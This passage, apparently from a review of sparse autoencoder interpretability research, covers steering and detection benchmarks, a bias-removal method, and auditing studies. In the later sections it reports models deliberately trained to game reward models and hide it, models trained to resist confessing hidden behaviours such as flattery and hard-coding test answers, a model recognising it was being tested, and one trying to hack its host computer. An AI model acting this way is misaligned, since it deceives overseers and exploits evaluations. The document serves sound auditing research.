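He also proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the features' labels and decides which ones the classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three of the shifted tasks, using a language model to choose the relevant features. Removing the less relevant ones raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the probes had lost because of the shift. These results give the approach little support, though three tasks are too few to settle whether it works.

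Whatever the outcome of the dispute, a linear probe is the better choice for someone who needs a detector and has labelled examples, because it takes less compute and works at least as well.

### Steering towards a named concept

Anthropic's most famous demonstrations were about steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench*, a benchmark for both detecting and steering concepts, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts came from machine-written labels for existing SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half of them positive.

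On detection, the difference between average activations scored an AUROC of 0.942, a linear probe 0.940 and the labelled SAE feature 0.695. Much of that gap was due to bad labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the best feature using the training examples, the SAE's score rose to 0.917. But a classifier that counted words in the text, without using the model, scored 0.914.

For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An output rated 1 for including the concept and 2 for each of the others scores 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by making the model produce incoherent text about the concept.

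Averaged over the four settings, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. The SAE feature scored 0.165, which put it between the two simple directions described earlier, the difference-of-averages steering vector (0.239) and the linear probe direction (0.098). Steering vectors had mostly lost to SAE features in Anthropic's own small, hand-picked comparison, but here, with 72 positive examples and concepts not chosen for success, the vector beat the feature in 58.7% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

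Choosing features by the training examples, which had helped so much with detection, slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157. One explanation, from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), is that some features mainly respond to what is in the text, while others mainly change what the model writes next, and few do both strongly. A feature that was active on the word "primary" had almost no effect on Gemma's writing until the team turned it up so far that the model repeated "school" over and over. Another feature, which promoted the word "hair", produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

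To find useful features, the team identified the 20 tokens that each feature's direction promotes most. They then turned the feature up on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measured how much more likely those tokens became. They dropped features that had little effect. The table compares the results on the larger Gemma model. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute than full fine-tuning, and ReFT-r1 is a supervised method, introduced with AxBench, that learns one direction for both detecting and steering.

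| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as run by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as run by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, as run by Arad and colleagues, best features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Part of the roughly threefold improvement appeared before any selection. When Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark with all the features, they got higher scores than AxBench had reported, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the language model's ratings are unstable. Compared with those rerun scores, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. Each concept was also paired with one feature, so dropping a feature dropped its concept from the average, while the baselines' scores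 cover all the concepts. The result shows that some features steer about as well as supervised methods, but it doesn't help a user whose concept is paired with a feature that steers badly.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make a similar case in a reply, *Steering LLMs?*, using a different method. They relabelled SAE features with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site they used. On several of the sites, these features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. Prompting still did better, and its scores rose with the new labels, possibly because the labels were simpler. The method also needs a labelled dataset, which removes some of the SAE's original advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, less suited to products than to research, where it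 can confirm what a feature represents.

Anthropic's other test from October 2024 had already shown some of these problems. In it, Esin Durmus and colleagues studied whether steering with features could reduce social bias. Wu and colleagues cite the study for the finding that stronger steering harms a model's other abilities, and they saw the same harm in every method they tried. Arad and colleagues cite it as evidence that the texts that activate a feature don't reliably predict its effect on the output.

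If that is true in general, making SAEs easier to interpret may not make them better at steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three models. They ranked the SAEs by how well a language model could predict when their features would be active, and again by steering score. The rank correlation was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that for a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better at steering about 65% of the time.

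Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much each changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by 52.5% on average over the method of Arad's team, and among the selected features the link between steering and interpretability disappeared. The best selection rule is still an open question. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal, and suggests also including features whose directions are similar to that of a trained probe.

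### Checking features against random baselines

Anthropic's strongest quantitative evidence in 2024 was that a language model could explain SAE features better than it could explain neurons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores for such explanations depend on the model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random copies got interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models, especially in the larger models.

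This does not mean the two sets of features were equally good. A random network still gives the same word the same starting activations each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for the word "file", and "active on the word 'file'" is an easy explanation to verify. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, but not in random ones, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. An earlier version of the paper was titled "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". The new title attributes the problem to the metrics, which the evidence supports.

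*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. Each data point was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones in a 100-dimensional space. Some directions appeared often and most appeared rarely, as concepts do in real text. Four SAE designs, each with the correct dictionary size and sparsity, explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per data point, recovered 43%.

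An SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right directions because, with so many directions in so small a space, many different combinations produce nearly the same point. Anthropic's 2024 SAEs explained a similar share of the variance in Sonnet's activations, but on this evidence that is weak evidence that their features are the model's own. It is less clear how far the 7 to 9% figure carries over to language models, because the outcome depends heavily on the SAE design and the data. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none.

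In the second half of the paper, the team used Gemma 2 2B to compare normal SAEs with versions whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted versions scored close to the normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

The directions that had to stay "close" to their starting values only needed to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with them, so each could turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that leaves room to learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, explained variance at one sparsity level fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from above 0.7 to around 0.6. Single-feature detection barely got worse, probably because a dictionary of more than 70,000 random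 directions will contain some that correlate with almost any concept. They presented their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and proposed that new designs should have to beat the frozen versions by a clear margin.

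## Removing a bias and finding a hidden objective without labelled examples

Probes and steering vectors did well in those comparisons because someone had already collected texts with and without the concept, which isn't always possible. Suppose every professor in a set of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman. The difference between the average activations on the two groups is roughly a profession direction plus a gender direction, and more biographies of the same kind will not separate them. An SAE trained on general text, which often mentions female professors and male nurses, may have learned separate features for gender and profession. A person could check what each feature responds to and switch off the ones for gender.

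### Does the problem arise in practice?

Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in tasks like this one, which involve overseeing what a model computes when no data isolates the computation of interest. He put only about 35% of the value in discovering problems nobody had anticipated. His more worrying example is a model that tells people what they already believe instead of what it has worked out to be true. If the people who label the data share a mistaken belief, this model gets the same scores as one that reports what it has worked out. He also thought a vague, approximate picture of the model should be enough to help, so the gaps in SAE dictionaries bothered him less than they bothered people who had hoped for a complete inventory.

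Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had also objected to Casper's "next paper" deadline, asked whether Marks expected the problem to arise in practice (*All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*). Shah did not expect it to if developers put as much effort into creating the missing data as they would otherwise put into interpretability.

Shah is clearly right about gender and profession, since anyone can find biographies of male nurses. Marks's other example is harder, because even if researchers wrote questions to which they know the answer and the labellers don't, they would still have to hope that what they learned carried over to questions nobody can answer. Marks's argument is therefore strongest for models that know more than their overseers, and no published test of SAEs covers that case well.

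### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

The experiment that Casper praised in May 2024 used the easier example. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained it on biographies of male professors and female nurses only. They then tried to make it judge profession instead of gender, without using any biographies that broke the pattern. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

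1. Estimate how much the classifier's output depends on each SAE feature. In this case, 67 features mattered.
2. Have a person inspect each one, by reading the texts that activate it most and the tokens that it makes more or less likely. The team judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some, for example, promoted words associated with women.
3. Set those features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
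4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with the features still switched off.

The team tested the result on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives accuracy in per cent. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 in the second column. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

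| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing 55 neurons, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining almost matched a classifier that had the missing labels. It also beat concept bottleneck probing, which needs no such labels either and classifies a text by how closely its activations match a list of named concepts. The team abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because a person could interpret almost none of them. Even when the team used the balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove, the result was much worse. The demonstration was unusually well controlled for 2024, with a real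 task and several baselines.

It lacked the most obvious baseline, however. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025), a LessWrong post, tested that baseline by deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies and training an ordinary probe on the rest. The probe reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group. With another model, a probe on the embeddings (the numbers a model assigns to each token before taking context into account) reached 92.7%, so the task hardly needs a language model.

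The author also repeated SHIFT, switching off only the 10 gender features found at the embedding stage, which can do little more than detect particular words. This gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, close to the full method's results without retraining. Switching off only the other 45 features gave 84% overall and 58.5% on the worst group.

The word-deletion result is slightly less impressive than its best score suggests, because that score came from a probe on layer 1 of Pythia. Somebody who had only the biased biographies would have had little reason to prefer that layer. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, word deletion scored 86.5%, against 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining.

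Marks nevertheless accepted the criticism. He distinguished between learning that a method works as intended and learning that it outperforms the alternatives. The experiment still shows that SHIFT works as intended, because switching off features could have left enough information about gender for the classifier to pick up again, and it didn't. It no longer shows that SHIFT outperforms the alternatives, which was Casper's standard. Marks also declined to defend SHIFT by arguing that it would keep working where word deletion fails. He pointed out that if SHIFT worked here only because it amounted to deleting words, it might fail in the same places. He took the results without embedding features as very weak evidence that SHIFT does more than delete words.

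The argument about missing labels still holds, since it never depended on this dataset. SHIFT could also reveal an unwanted cue that nobody had noticed, whereas deleting words requires knowing about the cue in advance. Marks was not sure, though, that interpretability is useful for finding such cues. The post's author did not think SHIFT was a bad method, but he wanted it tested on concepts that matter for safety, such as separating flattery from correctness in the models that score chatbots' answers. Later work had tried similar methods on more complex datasets with promising results, but he still considered the settings fairly artificial.

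### An auditing game

Anthropic's next test, reported in March 2025, was a game in which teams of researchers had to find what was wrong with a model without being told what to look for.

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second network that imitates the scores human raters give to answers. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five and new errors that the researchers introduced only at test time. This suggests it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

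Four teams investigated the model, with different levels of access to it and its training data. After a period of free exploration, each team received one example of the model's odd behaviour, and had to explain the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that could search the training data succeeded, and the fourth team failed. The key step for the successful teams was finding the small set of documents about reward-model errors, which more or less contained the answer.

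The fastest success came from a single researcher, who used an SAE and took 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features until finding one that responded strongly to the documents about reward models. Anthropic then tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, with the same sentence as the query. It found those documents just as well without using the model's activations, so the SAE result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that SAEs can extract knowledge a model would not reveal.

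SAEs succeeded in one kind of case where semantic search failed. If an auditor notices that the model has put chocolate in an omelette and searches the data for similar text, the search returns only recipes. But the features active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward-model errors as well as some for cooking. Switching the reward-model features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is the best evidence in the game for SAEs because it connects a specific oddity to a cause that the text doesn't mention, but a worked example doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

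Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking of only four teams, and said that its work did not yet show whether interpretability helps with audits in practice. The game was also unusually easy because the training data included documents describing the objective. Auditors would have no such documents to find if a model had acquired a bad objective through trial and error. Marks, who worked on the game, concluded from the semantic-search result that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised.

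### AuditBench

A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the four human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

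The team trained four models to have each behaviour, two using documents that described it and two using example conversations. In each pair, one model then had mild training against confessing and the other had stronger training that penalised confessions directly. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any was right. The team ran 16 investigations per model and configuration, more than 11,000 in total.

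The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools were "scaffolded black-box" tools, which work only with the model's text and use a second language model to write a varied batch of prompts. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the tool that forces the model to continue plain text instead of answering a user, 53.2% with the one that has the model write the user's next message, and 51.6% with the one that supplies the first words of the model's answer.

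The five "white-box" tools, which read or alter activations and include SAEs, did worse. The table shows how many percentage points they added, on average, to the success rate of chat alone.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Mild training against confessing | Stronger training |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| From example conversations | about 0 | −3.8 |

Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The gain in the first cell came from other tools. The best white-box tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a steering vector derived from confessions.

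SAEs did help in individual cases. For example, one of the models trained on documents was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. But on the same model it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools.

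A tool that finds real evidence can still help an agent very little, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three explanations. First, agents often fail to use a tool, or use it badly. When they had plain text completion without the scaffold, they never tried it in two thirds of runs. This is also why the scaffolds made such a difference, since the same three techniques did no better than chat without them. Second, noisy tools can distract an agent from questions it would otherwise have asked. Third, an agent may fail to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests, the SAE produced features about the format of competitive programming problems. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

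The comparison is much larger and better controlled than any that existed when Casper wrote, and Marks co-wrote it, so hostility to interpretability can't explain the result. One limitation for SAEs is that the tool showed the agent features from 50 generic prompts, not from responses the agent had found suspicious. Generic prompts may reveal little about a behaviour that appears only in particular contexts, and the omelette case, where SAEs had beaten semantic search, depended on looking at the features behind one odd answer. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might also infer more from the same clues. Still, the black-box tools were used by the same agent, and they are cheaper because nobody has to train an SAE first.

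### How Anthropic uses SAEs now

DeepMind's team had deprioritised SAEs by then, but Anthropic kept using them to investigate its own models before release. It reports the results in system cards, which accompany new models and describe how the company tested them.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's researchers found Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to recognise that it was being tested as training went on. SAE features related to evaluations also became active more often, and the researchers steered with these features to see how the model would behave if it did not recognise the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has sections on inhibiting and probing these representations, but none of its interpretability headings refers to a comparison between SAEs and simpler methods.

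For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used pairs of contrasting prompts to pick out groups of relevant features. Anthropic's next major system card, the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), covers a much more capable model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that card's methods, lists features such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

*The Story So Far* (2026), an overview by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes two tools used in the Mythos investigation. The researchers used a linear probe to measure whether the model recognised tests, a concept they could specify in advance. They used an SAE for a more open question, which was what was going on when the model tried to hack the computer it was running on. The active features represented security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure. When the researchers suppressed the first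 two, the model became more aggressive, apparently because those features had helped it recognise that an action was too risky. Suppressing them because of their labels would therefore have made the model less safe. In Alexander's account, each tool answered a different question, so these cases can't show whether a simpler method could have replaced the SAE.

Researchers at Anthropic also find SAEs cumbersome. An SAE produces a separate set of active features for every token, so one transcript can produce millions of activations, many of them about syntax or individual words. In June 2026, Anthropic described how members of its fellowship programme tried to fix this with turn-averaged SAEs, trained on the average activations over a whole message. In one example, a model wrongly answers that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE are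 about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature is about wrong answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the two kinds of SAE on a larger set of messages. It preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. But it identified the right message out of ten only 74% of the time from turn-averaged features, compared with 95% from ordinary ones. Both tests compare one SAE with another, and the June update gives no score for the simplest alternative, having a language model read the message and describe it.

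Anthropic has also developed a method that avoids lists of features. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that SAE outputs "don't speak for themselves". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe activations in ordinary English and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The method resembles an SAE, with a paragraph of text in place of the active features, and it also needs no labels.

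In a published comparison on a practical task, an automated auditing benchmark, agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed the baselines. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data, which every winning team in the 2025 game had needed. But Alexander warns that models trained to put activations into words tend to guess when they don't know, and errors are harder to spot in a fluent explanation than in a puzzling list of features.
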